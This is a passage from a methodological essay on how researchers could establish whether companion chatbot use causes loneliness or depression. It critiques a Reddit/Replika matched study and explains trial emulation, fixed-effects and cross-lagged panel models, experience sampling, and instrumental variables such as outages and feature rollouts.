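To measure loneliness, Yuan and colleagues trained a classifier on posts from r/lonely and calculated the share of each person's posts that it flagged. They used similar classifiers for depression, anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts. The propensity score was based on how much people posted, their use of the 500 most common words, psychological word counts, and earlier levels of each of these symptoms. The team then sorted people with similar scores into 70 strata, each with about 28 Replika users. The largest standardised difference fell from 0.42 to 0.23, which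 meets only the looser of the two common standards.

Replika users' loneliness language was 106% higher than that of the AI-assistant group and 63% higher than that of people who had not posted about AI. These percentages are large partly because few posts are about loneliness. The gaps were 0.19 and 0.14 standard deviations, which most psychologists would call small.

The table below gives the published figures for these two comparisons. The first three columns show how each group changed from the year before to the year after.

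| Language about | Replika users | AI-assistant users | No AI posts | Gap with AI-assistant users | Gap with no AI posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.03 | −0.47 | −0.30 | +106% | +63% |
| Suicidal thoughts | +0.12 | −0.10 | −0.17 | +28% | +38% |
| Depression | +0.08 | +0.18 | −0.04 | −5% (not significant) | +15% |
| Anxiety | +0.02 | +0.33 | −0.06 | −20% | +10% (not significant) |

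The sign of the estimated effect on depression and anxiety depends on the comparison group. Replika users became less anxious relative to people who use AI assistants, and perhaps slightly more anxious relative to people who don't post about AI. If both groups were good approximations of how Replika users would have fared without Replika, the two estimates should agree. For suicidal thoughts and loneliness, the estimates have the same sign in both comparisons.

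The choice of method can also change the direction of the result. Using a difference-in-differences regression, the team found a significant increase in depression language relative to AI-assistant users, but its matched comparison with the same group showed a small decrease.

### Why the comparison groups matter so much

Loneliness language barely changed among Replika users. Almost the whole gap comes from falls in the comparison groups.

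This depends on what the change columns mean, and the paper labels them only as mean differences. They appear to be proportional changes, so that −0.47 is a fall of 47%. If so, Replika users finished at 1.03 times their starting level and AI-assistant users at 0.53 times theirs. Dividing 1.03 by 0.53 gives 1.94, a gap of 94%, which is near the reported 106%. The same calculation gives 24% for suicidal thoughts (reported as 28%) and −23% for anxiety (reported as −20%). For loneliness in the group without AI posts, it gives 47%, which is further from the reported 63%, but the sign and rough size match the reported figures in every case.

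Difference-in-differences uses the change among controls to estimate how users would have changed without Replika, so a fall in loneliness among the controls is not in itself a flaw. If loneliness was declining across Reddit but not among Replika users, Replika may have kept them lonely.

But regression to the mean would also produce falls among the controls, and the team matched on earlier loneliness. If Replika users are usually lonelier than other Redditors, the strata will contain other Redditors who happened to be lonely that year, and many of them will have recovered by the next. I doubt that this explains everything, because the AI-assistant group's anxiety language rose by a third, although the team had matched on anxiety too. Random noise can't explain much of the fall either, since people in the group without AI posts wrote more than 2,000 posts and comments each on average over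 the two years. But having more posts only makes the measure of loneliness in a given year more accurate, and people who were temporarily lonely that year would still tend to recover.

 

Yuan and colleagues checked for parallel trends by visually comparing smoothed curves for each group, and saw no systematic divergence in the year before the first post. This is weaker evidence than usual because matching on that year's symptoms makes the groups more similar in that year, and regression to the mean would show up only afterwards.

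### A first post is not a first use

The "treatment" in this study begins with a person's first post in a Replika forum. Someone may have used Replika for a year before posting, in which case the "before" year is also a year of use. Others may post before they have really started using it. The team paraphrases one post by a person who was losing friends, felt lonely and asked whether Replika could help and was worth the cost. If that was the person's first post in the forum, their loneliness would count as occurring after treatment.

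People also have reasons for posting when they do. Replika's abrupt removal of erotic roleplay in early 2023 distressed many users, and some of them may have joined a forum to complain. Their language would then reflect the loss of the feature rather than the effect of having a companion.

Posts in Replika forums may also distort the outcome measure. Yuan and colleagues used people's whole Reddit timelines and don't describe removing these posts. By definition, nobody in the treatment group had posted in those forums before the start date. Afterwards they had a new place to discuss companionship, and a classifier trained on r/lonely may well flag such discussions.

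A rough calculation suggests that this could matter a great deal. The difference-in-differences estimates for loneliness, 0.58% and 0.44%, are far smaller than 106% and 63%, apparently because the units differ. The same column gives 149% for readability, where the matched comparison gives 5%, which makes sense only if the column holds raw changes multiplied by 100. The loneliness estimates would then be 0.58 and 0.44 percentage points, or about one extra lonely post in every 170 to 230. Together with the proportional changes, they would imply that the classifier flagged about 1.2% of posts at the start.

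Suppose that 5% of Replika users' later posts were in Replika forums, and that the classifier flagged 12% of those as lonely. Those posts alone would contribute 0.6 percentage points. Since the total hardly moved from 1.2%, loneliness in these users' other posts would have fallen by over 40%, about as much as among AI-assistant users, and the whole gap between the two groups would come from the Replika forums. The 5% and 12% are invented, but the team could get real figures by repeating the analysis without Replika forums.

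### How the team defends the result

Yuan and colleagues argue that randomly assigning people to use a sensitive, personal technology is impractical and unethical, and that assigned use would not resemble real companionship. The argument is fair for assigning someone a virtual partner, but it applies less to asking existing users to stop for a while, as Zhao and colleagues did with ChatGPT.

The team also interviewed 18 users of companion chatbots. Some described withdrawing from other people, including one who said of friends, "I feel like Replika is enough for me." Others had turned to chatbots because they were lonely, or used them to rehearse difficult conversations. The interviews make it plausible that the chatbots increase some people's isolation, but they also contain plenty of evidence of selection into use.

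The paper acknowledges that it can't establish true causality, that life events could have affected the results, and that people who post about Replika are probably more engaged than users who don't. HIIT, a Finnish research institute, was less careful when it publicized the work in *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, calling it "one of the first causal, long-term examinations" of its subject.

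### Writing down the trial first

Many of the Reddit study's difficulties come from an unclear starting point. Target trial emulation is a way to avoid them. Researchers write the protocol of the randomised trial they would have liked to run, and then follow it as closely as their data allow. *Diet quality and depressive symptoms in older adults* did this for ultra-processed food, with a protocol that covered eligibility, the diets to compare, assignment, outcomes, follow-up and analysis. A protocol for companion chatbots might look like this, if researchers had a monthly survey linked to account records:

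| Part of the protocol | The trial | The emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults who have never used a companion chatbot | Survey members with no earlier account |
| Strategies | Start using one, or don't | Open an account this month, or don't |
| Assignment | Random | Matching or weighting on last month's answers |
| Time zero | Day of assignment | Day the account opens, and the same day for the matched non-user |
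| Outcome | Loneliness six months later | The same |

Time zero, when follow-up starts, should also be when a person becomes eligible and starts using the chatbot. In the Reddit study, these events can be months apart. People also qualified as active users by writing "my Replika", which they may have done long after their first post. Eligibility therefore depended on something that happened after time zero, which excluded anyone who tried the app, asked one question in the forum and gave up.

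The table includes only new users because established users are the ones who didn't quit, and they have already experienced the early effects. Suppose a chatbot adds two points to people's depression scores in the first month and nothing after that. A woman who started in January and joins a study in June has those two points in her baseline score. Her score then stays the same, so an analysis that adjusts for the baseline finds no effect.

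Even a well-designed emulation loses participants. Researchers can estimate each person's probability of staying and weight those who stay by the inverse of that probability, so that someone who had a 20% chance of staying counts as five people. This corrects the sample if dropout depends only on recorded traits. The weights can't account for something that happened after the last questionnaire, such as a sudden onset of depression.

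The diet study repeated its analysis without people who already had depressive symptoms at time zero, and again without people who were taking antidepressants. This makes it less likely that existing depression was mistaken for an effect of food. Researchers could make the same exclusions in studies of chatbot users.

### An emulated trial of AI use and depression

Perlis and colleagues published such an emulation in *BMJ Mental Health* in May 2026, four months after their cross-sectional survey appeared. It used older data than the survey did, from three waves between 18 June 2024 and 8 January 2025 in which 19,099 American adults reported how often they used generative AI. The high-frequency group was the 2,862 people (15.0%) who used it at least several times a week. Of the full sample, 3,109 people (16.3%) returned for follow-up.

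High-frequency users scored 0.18 points lower on the PHQ-9 at follow-up in the main weighted analysis (95% CI −0.94 to 0.59). There was no significant effect under other definitions of the outcome either.

If the assumptions hold, the interval rules out an average increase of more than about 0.6 points, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Patients in the British research described earlier noticed changes of about 1.7 to 2 points, and *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* uses a stricter threshold of 3.3. So the result is strong evidence that frequent AI use wasn't making the typical American much more depressed within a few months. It doesn't show that AI use helps, since the interval includes zero.

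The cross-sectional survey found that people who used AI daily scored about one point higher than people who never used it. According to HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression*, the team thinks such earlier findings "may have arisen from confounding". Confounding is probably at least part of the explanation, but the two studies also defined users differently.

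In the 2025 survey, 1,832 of the 3,984 respondents who used AI at least several times a week used it less than daily. If the survey's gaps for daily use (1.08 points, or 0.86 for several times a day) were entirely causal, and less frequent use had no effect, people who used AI at least several times a week would score about 0.5 points higher, on average, than people who used it less. That difference is within the emulated trial's interval, so the null result makes a one-point effect of daily use less likely but can't quite exclude one.

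### What could still be hidden

Dropout is the most obvious worry, because 84% of participants did not answer again. Suppose that AI use made one in ten high-frequency users worse by ten points, an average harm of one point. If those people were half as likely as the others to answer again, they would make up about 5% of the high-frequency users who returned, and the average harm would appear to be about half a point. The confidence interval could not exclude a harm of that size. Dropout could also make AI use look more harmful than it is, if people who felt better lost interest in surveys.

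The follow-up was also short, with all three waves falling within seven months. That is enough time for a bad habit to affect someone's mood, but perhaps not for friendships to fade. The study measured exposure as current frequency of use, so many of the high-frequency users had probably been using AI for some time. If it had harmed them in 2023, their baseline scores would already reflect the harm.

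An average effect near zero can also hide serious harm to a few people. Perlis and colleagues tested whether the effect differed between groups using causal forests, which repeatedly split the sample by recorded traits and compare the estimated effects across the resulting groups. They found no significant differences (p = 0.81). But if high-frequency users returned at the same rate as everyone else, only about 470 of them were left to split, and the method can't find a vulnerable group if the survey didn't record the traits that make its members vulnerable. The team accepts that it can't rule out harm to vulnerable people.

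The exposure also combined personal use with work and school use. Probably few people in 2024 used AI several times a week mainly for company, so any effect of companionship would be heavily diluted. The Reddit study has the opposite limitation, because it covers people attached enough to write "my Replika" and provides little evidence about people who use ChatGPT to draft emails. The emulated trial's main outcome was depression, and its result could be correct even if AI use makes people slightly lonelier, as the deactivation experiment suggests.

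## Comparing people with themselves over time

Matching works only on traits that researchers recorded. If they survey the same people repeatedly, they can instead compare each person's loneliness in months of heavy chatbot use with their loneliness in months of light use. Anything that stays the same, such as temperament or upbringing, can't explain the difference, even if the survey didn't ask about it.

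### What cancels and what doesn't

The usual tool is a fixed-effects regression. For person i in month t,

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + β·Xᵢₜ + error

Y is loneliness and X is hours of chatbot use. αᵢ is a constant for that person, and it absorbs every influence on their loneliness that doesn't change during the study. Averaging the equation over a person's months, and subtracting that average from each month, gives

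Yᵢₜ − Ȳᵢ = β·(Xᵢₜ − X̄ᵢ) + error

αᵢ has disappeared, so nobody needs to measure it. The estimate of β depends only on how far people depart from their own averages.

This can reverse the sign of an association. Here are three invented people, each in two different months.

| | Lighter month: hours a week | Loneliness | Heavier month: hours a week | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
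| Ben | 8 | 5 | 12 | 4 |
| Cleo | 16 | 7 | 20 | 6 |

Cleo uses chatbots far more than Ana and is far lonelier. An ordinary regression on all six monthly observations gives 0.21 points more loneliness for each extra weekly hour. But each of the three people is one point less lonely in the month with four more weekly hours, so the fixed-effects estimate is −0.25 points per hour. If each person had been equally lonely in both months, the fixed-effects estimate would have been zero, even though Cleo would still have been lonelier than Ana.

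Constant reporting errors also cancel out. A man who always overstates his use by an hour a day does so in both months, so the error doesn't affect the measured change. Ferguson's objection that depressed people overestimate their use of technology would therefore matter only if people overestimated more in the months when they felt worse.

Comparing people with themselves doesn't remove confounding by things that change during the study, which is called time-varying confounding. A man whose relationship ends in June may be two points lonelier that month and spend five more hours a week with a chatbot. Even if the chatbot has no effect on him, each extra hour will appear to make him 0.4 points lonelier. Researchers can adjust for a break-up if they ask about it, but slower changes, such as drifting apart from a friend, are hard to capture in a questionnaire.

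The estimate of β also leaves out anyone whose use never varies, such as someone who talks to a companion chatbot every night of the study, although the chatbot may affect that person more than anyone else. Each person's loneliness may also change little over time. In *Lonely Individuals Show Distinct Patterns of Social Media Engagement* (2025), lasting differences between people made up 68% to 70% of the variation in loneliness that the model's predictors left unexplained.

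A study can survey the same people twice without making a within-person comparison. Zhang and colleagues surveyed Character.AI users twice, a year apart, but used regressions to compare different people who had started with the same well-being. Of the 439 people who answered the second survey, 108 had stopped using Character.AI. Researchers could use the same data to check whether those people's well-being improved more than that of the 331 who continued, although some may have quit because they had met someone, which could itself have improved their well-being.

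*Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy* makes a similar criticism of the randomised study by MIT and OpenAI, which related participants' amount of use to their final loneliness, adjusting for their loneliness at the start. It gives the example of a hypothetical participant, Jonny, whose loneliness score falls from 32 to 22 but is still higher than most people's. It argues that the loneliest participants may have used the chatbot more, and recommends analysing each person's change in score. The adjustment handles Jonny's case better than the paper suggests, because it compares him with other people who started near 32, and he has done well compared with them. But the adjustment is incomplete, because one questionnaire measures initial loneliness imprecisely. Change scores can also mislead, because people with very high first scores tend to improve whatever they do.

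### Starting at a low point

An unusually bad month is often followed by a more ordinary one. This regression to the mean matters a great deal in studies of chatbots if people try them when they feel worst. In the example below, a woman starts using a companion app in her worst month, and the app has no effect on her.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the app | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
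| Loneliness | 4 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Suppose a chatbot user's loneliness score over six months averages 4.0 without the app and 5.0 with it. A fixed-effects regression compares these averages and estimates that the app made her one point lonelier. A company that surveys her on the day she signs up, and again over the next three months, sees her score fall from 7 to an average of 4.3 and concludes that the app helped. The results differ because the regression uses her months without the app as the baseline, while the company uses the day she signed up.

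Most studies without a comparison group resemble the company's. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 299 American adults who began with at least moderate symptoms of depression or anxiety and used a chatbot built for mental health. The team has ties to Slingshot AI, the chatbot's maker. By ten weeks, depression had fallen by 0.93 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.79, which are large improvements.

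Some rough arithmetic shows how much of such an improvement could come from regression to the mean. Suppose that the average adult scores 6.5 on the PHQ-9, that scores ten weeks apart correlate at 0.7, and that a study's recruits average 15. With no treatment at all, their expected score ten weeks later is

6.5 + 0.7 × (15 − 6.5) ≈ 12.5

which is a fall of about 2.5 points. Since nobody with a low score could join, the recruits' scores are bunched together. If their standard deviation is 4.5 points, the fall is nearly 0.6 standard deviations.

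These numbers are invented, and Hull and colleagues admitted people for anxiety as well as depression, so their sample was less extreme on either one. Regression to the mean probably doesn't account for all of a 0.93 drop. The rest of the drop also includes ordinary recovery and any other treatment people started when they felt bad. Hull and colleagues found that more engaged users had better outcomes, which may mean that the chatbot works, or that people who are getting better are more willing to keep using it.

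### A usual level and a temporary deviation

Ordinary fixed-effects regression goes wrong when past loneliness affects later use, as it did for the woman with the companion app. The random-intercept cross-lagged panel model deals with this by combining the two-wave model described earlier with a separate constant for each person. As *The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness* explains, the constant (the random intercept) captures stable differences between people. With D for distress and U for chatbot use, the first step is to split every score:

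Dᵢₜ = average at wave t + Aᵢ + dᵢₜ

Uᵢₜ = average at wave t + Bᵢ + uᵢₜ

Aᵢ is how far the person's usual distress lies above or below other people's, and dᵢₜ is how far they are from their own usual level at wave t. If the average loneliness score is 4 and a woman usually scores 5, her A is 1. In a month when she scores 7, her d is 2. The second step applies the lagged equations to the deviations alone:

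dₜ = c·dₜ₋₁ + δ·uₜ₋₁ + error

uₜ = a·uₜ₋₁ + b·dₜ₋₁ + error

A positive δ means that people were more distressed than usual for them after a period in which they used chatbots more than usual. For reverse causation, a positive b means that people used chatbots more than usual after a period in which they were more distressed than usual. Ana, Ben and Cleo's lasting differences would appear only as a correlation between A and B.

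*Beyond access*, a study of Chinese older adults, shows how much comparing people with themselves can change the result. People whose use of digital technology was persistently narrow also had persistently more depressive symptoms (the correlation between the usual levels was 0.56). When a person's use differed from their usual level, their mood tended to differ from its usual level at the same wave. But a change from usual use did not predict a change from usual mood at the next wave (coefficient −0.01, interval −0.11 to 0.10). Comparisons between people alone would have suggested that varied use protects against depression, which the lagged results don't support.

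The random-intercept model can be hard to fit to the data. It failed to reach a stable solution with Hu's student data. In *The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness*, the model failed when the researchers adjusted for partner status, work and health at every wave, so they used only the values from the first wave. Someone who lost a partner halfway through would still have counted as partnered. A within-person model can't by itself remove confounding from changes like this.

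### Four surveys in a year

*How does turning to AI for companionship predict loneliness and vice versa?* (Folk and Dunn, *Psychological Science*, 2026) reports the most relevant repeated survey of chatbot users. Folk and Dunn surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Hedrih (2026) gives more detail in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. Of the 2,149 people who took part, 979 completed all four surveys and 466 completed three. Each survey asked how often they had used chatbots for social purposes in the past four months, including seeking companionship, having regular conversations and asking for advice about life decisions. Between 26% and 30% had done so in each survey, and the average frequency barely changed over the year.

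Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways, and the results differed. On a single question about emotional isolation, the influence seemed to run in both directions. People who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and heavier chatbot use also predicted more isolation four months later. On a broader scale of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict lower connection.

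Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that feelings of isolation come and go, while social connection is a more stable part of how people see themselves. A few months of chatbot use might affect the feelings without changing the self-image. This is plausible, and it would make the measure of isolation more sensitive than the measure of social connection.

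There is a less interesting explanation, however. The abstract doesn't name the statistical model or give effect sizes. If it was an ordinary cross-lagged model, lasting differences between people could produce much of this pattern without any influence in either direction. By the formulas given earlier for that model, the false effect of use on loneliness gets smaller as the loneliness measure gets more stable. Suppose that use and loneliness correlate at 0.2 because of lasting differences, and that use correlates with itself at 0.6 from wave to wave. The results would then look like this:

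| Measure of loneliness | Its correlation with itself | Loneliness → later use | Use → later loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluctuating single question | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Stable scale (reversed, so that high means lonely) | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The false effect of use on loneliness is about three times as large for the single question as for the scale. With about 2,000 people, even the scale's false effect of 0.03 would probably be significant, so lasting differences alone don't explain why the scale showed no significant effect. They would still contribute to the gap between the two measures' results.

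A random-intercept model would prevent this, but single questions are also noisier than scales, and noise causes a milder version of the same error. Suppose that chatbot use has no effect, that temporary deviations in use and isolation correlate at 0.3, and that 40% of a deviation in isolation carries over to the next wave. If half of the variation in a single question is noise, use will appear to increase isolation, with an estimated effect of about 0.04. For a scale with only 10% noise, the estimate will be about 0.01.

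Life events are another possible source of error. According to Hedrih, the surveys asked about several, including break-ups, relocations, new relationships and becoming a parent, and the analysis controlled for them. A break-up tended to precede a fall in social connection four months later but not a rise in chatbot use, so break-ups may not confound the results much. But a person who turns to a chatbot after a break-up probably does so within days, and a test for more use at the next survey could miss it.

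Folk and Dunn caution against strong conclusions because their analyses were exploratory. Researchers who explore their data can try several measures and models, and some will give a significant result by chance. The finding that lonelier people later use chatbots more is better supported because it held for both measures. The finding that chatbot use leads to loneliness depends on one question and needs to be tested in a study whose question and model are fixed in advance.

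### How long to wait before asking again

Folk and Dunn waited four months between surveys. A Finnish panel shows how much the length of that gap can matter, although it concerns the internet in general and started before ChatGPT existed. For *The Dynamic and Reciprocal Relationship Between Problematic Internet Use and Loneliness*, Marttila, Koivula and colleagues (2026) surveyed 753 adults six times, at six-month intervals from spring 2021 to autumn 2023. They measured problematic use with a scale of compulsive internet use, which includes questions such as how often people think about the internet when they are offline. They measured loneliness by adding up the answers to three questions.

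The team used dynamic panel models, which remove stable differences between people, as fixed effects do, but also let a person's last score influence the next one. When people's internet use was more compulsive than usual, they were also lonelier than usual at the same survey. A one standard deviation increase in compulsive use was associated with 0.14 standard deviations more loneliness, and the reverse coefficient was 0.12. Neither predicted the other six months later. The lagged coefficient of compulsive use on loneliness was −0.037, with an interval from about −0.09 to 0.02, and in the other direction it was 0.038. Adding a 12-month lag made no difference.

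Read alone, the same-wave results suggest that compulsive internet use and loneliness affect each other. The lagged results don't, but Marttila and colleagues think it would be a mistake to conclude from them that there is no effect. They imagine a person who scores low on both measures, starts using the internet heavily four months later because of stress, and feels lonelier a month after that. Both scores are high at the next survey, so changes that happened weeks apart look simultaneous.

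The null result at six months is still informative. If heavy internet use gradually weakened people's friendships, loneliness should have risen by then, but the confidence interval is compatible with at most a small increase. The study could have missed a much slower effect, or one confined to the few people whose use was severe.

The same-wave result is harder to interpret. Marttila and colleagues describe it as a reciprocal effect, but the two coefficients come from separate models, one treating compulsive use as the cause of same-wave loneliness and the other treating it as the effect. Both coefficients estimate the same tendency for compulsive use and loneliness to rise together, so they don't show that the influence runs both ways. A third factor, such as losing a job, might have raised both. The team tested this possibility by adding measures of stress and general mental health at each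 wave, and the estimates changed only slightly.

Measurement error may also have hidden some lagged effects. Differences in people's usual levels accounted for 76.5% of the variation in loneliness, and changes within people accounted for the other 23.5%. The loneliness questions had an internal consistency of 0.86, so roughly 14% of the total variation is random error, all of which is counted as change within people. More than half of the measured change may therefore be error. When loneliness is the supposed cause, this alone would shrink its estimated effect by more than half. A chatbot study with a three-question loneliness scale would have the same problem.

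### Days and hours

Researchers who suspect a fast process can ask people several times a day how they feel. Psychologists call this experience sampling or ecological momentary assessment. It reduces memory errors and lets researchers compare each person with themselves dozens of times.

In one study in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, people used a companion chatbot over a week, and on average they felt less lonely right after using it. Using it could still be harmful over months, because a lonely person may feel better for an hour but call friends less often.

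In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer. They recruited 102 Australian adults who already used role-play companions and built a platform for them modelled on Character.AI. For a week, participants chatted with a character every day and reported their mood with an emoji when they logged in, after five minutes and after ten. Participants then stopped using the platform for a week. They answered the PHQ-8 depression questionnaire before the first week and at the end of each week.

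The team divided participants into four groups by their initial depression, loneliness and social anxiety. Mood rose during sessions in all four, though not significantly among the 12 people whose main problem was anxiety. That group's daily mood scores fell from the first day to the sixth, the opposite of the change within sessions. But the group is tiny, and the team tested several different stretches of days.

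Depression fell over the first week in the two groups with raised depression scores. Regression to the mean is a plausible cause of both declines, because the team formed the groups from the first questionnaire and then measured them again. If it were the only cause, scores in the healthiest group should have risen slightly, but they stayed flat. All participants used the chatbot, so the study can't show what would have happened to the distressed groups without it.

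The more alarming result is that depression rose again in one group of ten people after they stopped. Deng and colleagues call this a significant reversal and warn that short-term relief may mask longer-term deterioration. Their published figures don't support this. They report a test statistic of 1.05 and a p-value of 0.040, but a statistic of 1.05 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.29. One of the two numbers must be wrong, and even if 0.040 is correct, it would be weak evidence from ten people.

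This design also can't compare days with and without a chatbot during the first week, because everyone was supposed to chat every day. *Adolescents' Daily Affect Predicts Their Mobile Phone Use* has a more suitable design, combining recorded phone use with daily mood reports across 3,192 daily observations. Teenagers' mood predicted their phone use, but their phone use did not predict their mood. If the same is true of chatbots, some of the same-day association between use and distress is reverse causation. However, people use phones for so many activities that the result may not carry over.

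Platform data would make the measurement of exposure in such studies much stronger. A log records that someone opened ChatGPT at 11.40 p.m. and wrote for 50 minutes, so researchers can tell whether the conversation came before or after a bad mood. They can test lags of an hour, a day or a month without choosing one in advance. They also get hundreds of days of data for each person, so they can estimate that person's usual level of use far more precisely than they could from four surveys.

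The logs lack an equally regular measure of the outcome. Phang and colleagues surveyed ChatGPT users only once, and Sehgal and colleagues measured depression only once. With one score per person, researchers can't compare a person's mood at different times, however many messages the log contains.

Asking about mood inside the app, as Deng and colleagues did, solves only part of the problem, because it gives no readings for the days when people don't open the app, and researchers need those days for comparison. A better study would send the question to people's phones at random times, whether or not they had been chatting, and link the answers to the log. An argument at work could still cause both a long evening with a chatbot and a miserable next morning, so the study would also have to ask how people felt before they logged in and what had happened that day.

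## Instrumental variables: outages, bans and product changes

Comparing people with themselves still leaves confounding by changes that a survey didn't ask about, such as the loss of a job. Economists can deal with this, without knowing about those changes, by using an instrumental variable, or instrument. This is an outside event that changed how much people used something, for reasons unconnected with how they felt. Suppose a wiring fault cuts off ChatGPT for every second household in a country. If those households become less lonely than the rest, job losses can't explain the difference, because they are equally common in both groups.

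### Four conditions

Let Z be 1 for people whom the event reaches and 0 for everyone else, let X be chatbot use, and let Y be loneliness. Z is a valid instrument if

- it changes X (relevance);
- it reaches people as if at random, so it shares no causes with Y (independence);
- it affects Y only by changing X (exclusion);
- it doesn't raise some people's use while lowering other people's (monotonicity).

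Researchers can confirm the first condition from data and partly check the second by comparing recorded traits, but they mostly have to argue for the other two. The wiring fault would violate the third condition if losing the service frightened or annoyed people.

### The Wald estimator

Suppose that Y = β·X + u, where β is the effect of use and u is everything else that affects loneliness. Averaging this equation in each group and subtracting gives

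E[Y | Z=1] − E[Y | Z=0] = β·( E[X | Z=1] − E[X | Z=0] ) + ( E[u | Z=1] − E[u | Z=0] )

If independence and exclusion hold, the last bracket is zero, and therefore

β = ( E[Y | Z=1] − E[Y | Z=0] ) / ( E[X | Z=1] − E[X | Z=0] )

This ratio is the Wald estimator. Economists call the difference in use (the denominator) the first stage and the difference in the outcome (the numerator) the reduced form.

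Suppose a company offers a new voice feature to a random half of its users. Of those offered it, 60% become heavy users, compared with 40% of the others, and average loneliness is 0.02 standard deviations higher in the group offered the feature than in the other group. The offer turned only one person in five from a light user into a heavy one, so the estimated effect of heavy use on those people is five times the difference between the groups (0.02 / 0.20), or 0.10 standard deviations.

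Dividing by the first stage magnifies errors in the same way. If the feature itself adds 0.01 to loneliness by another route, perhaps because a synthetic voice reminds people that nobody is there, then only 0.01 of the increase came from heavy use. The true effect is 0.05, and the estimate is 0.05 too high. In general, the error is the direct effect divided by the first stage.

Measuring use only as heavy or not heavy can also cause this problem. If the feature makes people who were already heavy users spend more time on the app, and this adds 0.02 to their loneliness, the overall difference in loneliness rises by 0.008 (40% of 0.02). Dividing that by the 20-percentage-point increase in heavy use adds 0.04 to the estimate, because the calculation wrongly attributes the extra loneliness to people who became heavy users because of the feature.

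### The people whose use changed

In this example, 40% of people would be heavy users without the offer and another 40% would not be even with it. The offer changes the behavior of only the remaining 20%, whom economists call compliers. The estimate of 0.10 is the average effect on compliers, known as the local average treatment effect. It may be a poor guide to the effect on someone who already talks to a companion every night. Random assignment in an experiment is also an instrument. Zhao and colleagues report a local effect in their supplement because, among participants who were assigned to two weeks without AI and finished the study, 19% did not fully comply.

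The fourth condition matters because the effect on people who react the opposite way is subtracted from the effect on the others. Suppose the feature turns 25% of people into heavy users and puts off another 5% who would have been heavy users. The first stage is still 20 percentage points. If heavy use adds 0.1 to loneliness in the larger group and 0.5 in the smaller one, the reduced form is 0.25 × 0.1 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0. The estimated effect is therefore zero, even though heavy use makes everyone in both groups lonelier.

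### Weak instruments

An instrument is weak if it barely changes use. If the voice feature raised heavy use from 40% to only 42%, a direct effect of 0.01 standard deviations would put the estimate off by 0.5 standard deviations. With a 20-point rise in heavy use, the same direct effect would put it off by only 0.05.

Weak instruments also require very large samples. A trial that could assign heavy use directly would need about 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10. A study using an instrument would need that number divided by the square of the first stage, which is about 78,000 people if the feature shifted heavy use by 20 percentage points and nearly 8 million if it shifted heavy use by two points.

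In smaller samples, a weak instrument pulls the estimate back towards the confounded comparison it was meant to replace. Suppose a company offers a new feature to a randomly chosen group of users. By chance, that group will contain slightly more or slightly fewer people who would have used chatbots heavily anyway. If the feature has little effect on use, this chance imbalance accounts for most of the difference in use between the groups. If people who would use chatbots heavily anyway are lonelier, the group with more of them will also be lonelier, even if chatbots have no effect on loneliness.

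To check for this, researchers calculate an F statistic. With a single instrument, F is the square of the ratio of the first-stage estimate to its standard error, and a common rule of thumb is that it should be at least 10. With 1,000 people, the 20-point shift gives an F of about 42 and the two-point shift gives about 0.4.

### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook's rollout was an unusually good natural experiment, meaning an event outside researchers' control that partly substitutes for random assignment. Facebook began in 2004 and reached some campuses before others until it opened to the general public in 2006 (American Economic Association, *Social media and depression*). Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, combined the arrival dates with data on students' mental health. They used a form of difference-in-differences, comparing changes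 at colleges that had just received Facebook with changes at colleges that did not have it yet.

Students' mental health got worse where Facebook arrived. Todesco (2022), in *Using social media may be hazardous to your mental health*, reports increases of 9% for depression and 12% for generalised anxiety disorder. They also became more likely to report that poor mental health had harmed their academic performance. Braghieri and colleagues think the likely reason is that students compared themselves unfavourably with others.

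The design is strong because other national events of 2005 affected students both with and without Facebook. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, distinguishes the study from the many that rely on national charts with a vertical line at the date a technology arrived. A chart of American loneliness with a line at ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would have the same defect as those charts, because it could not separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effects of everything else that changed that winter.

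Facebook started at Harvard and spread early to other selective universities, so its order of arrival was not random. Difference-in-differences removes lasting gaps between colleges, but it does not remove the bias that would arise if mental health worsened faster at selective colleges. The 9% is also a reduced-form estimate, which measures the effect of Facebook's arrival at a college. Dividing it by the share of students who joined would give the effect of joining only if Facebook's arrival did not affect students who stayed off the site. That condition would fail if, for example, those students missed parties because the invitations were on Facebook.

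ChatGPT had no such waiting list. Almost anyone with an internet connection in most countries could open an account on its first day, and companion apps spread through the same app stores everywhere. Researchers therefore have to rely on events that affected one country, one age group or one app, or that lasted a few hours.

No published study seems to have used any of these events as an instrument to estimate how chatbot use affects loneliness, distress or well-being. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) found little research of any kind on the causal effect of chatbot use on mental health. Each of the main candidates has trouble meeting at least one of the conditions for a valid instrument.

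| Event | Changes use? | As good as random? | Affects mood only through use? | Could push some people the other way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service outage | Yes, for hours | Mostly, unless heavy demand caused it | No, if it upsets people | Unlikely |
| Italy's ChatGPT ban | Yes, but some got round it | One country, one date | Doubtful | Yes, through publicity |
| Staggered feature release | Depends on the feature | Not if paying users get it first | Not if it changes the conversations | Possibly |
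| Price rise | Probably | Rarely | Roughly, if it is small | Yes, if people want their money's worth |
| Replika's removal of erotic role-play | Not measured | Everyone at once | No | Probably |
| Retirement of GPT-4o | Changes the model more than the hours | Everyone at once | No | Probably |
| Character.AI's limits on minors | Yes, except for false ages | Perhaps, close to age 18 | Not at first | Unlikely |
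| Company A/B test | If designed to | Yes | Depends on the feature | Depends on the feature |

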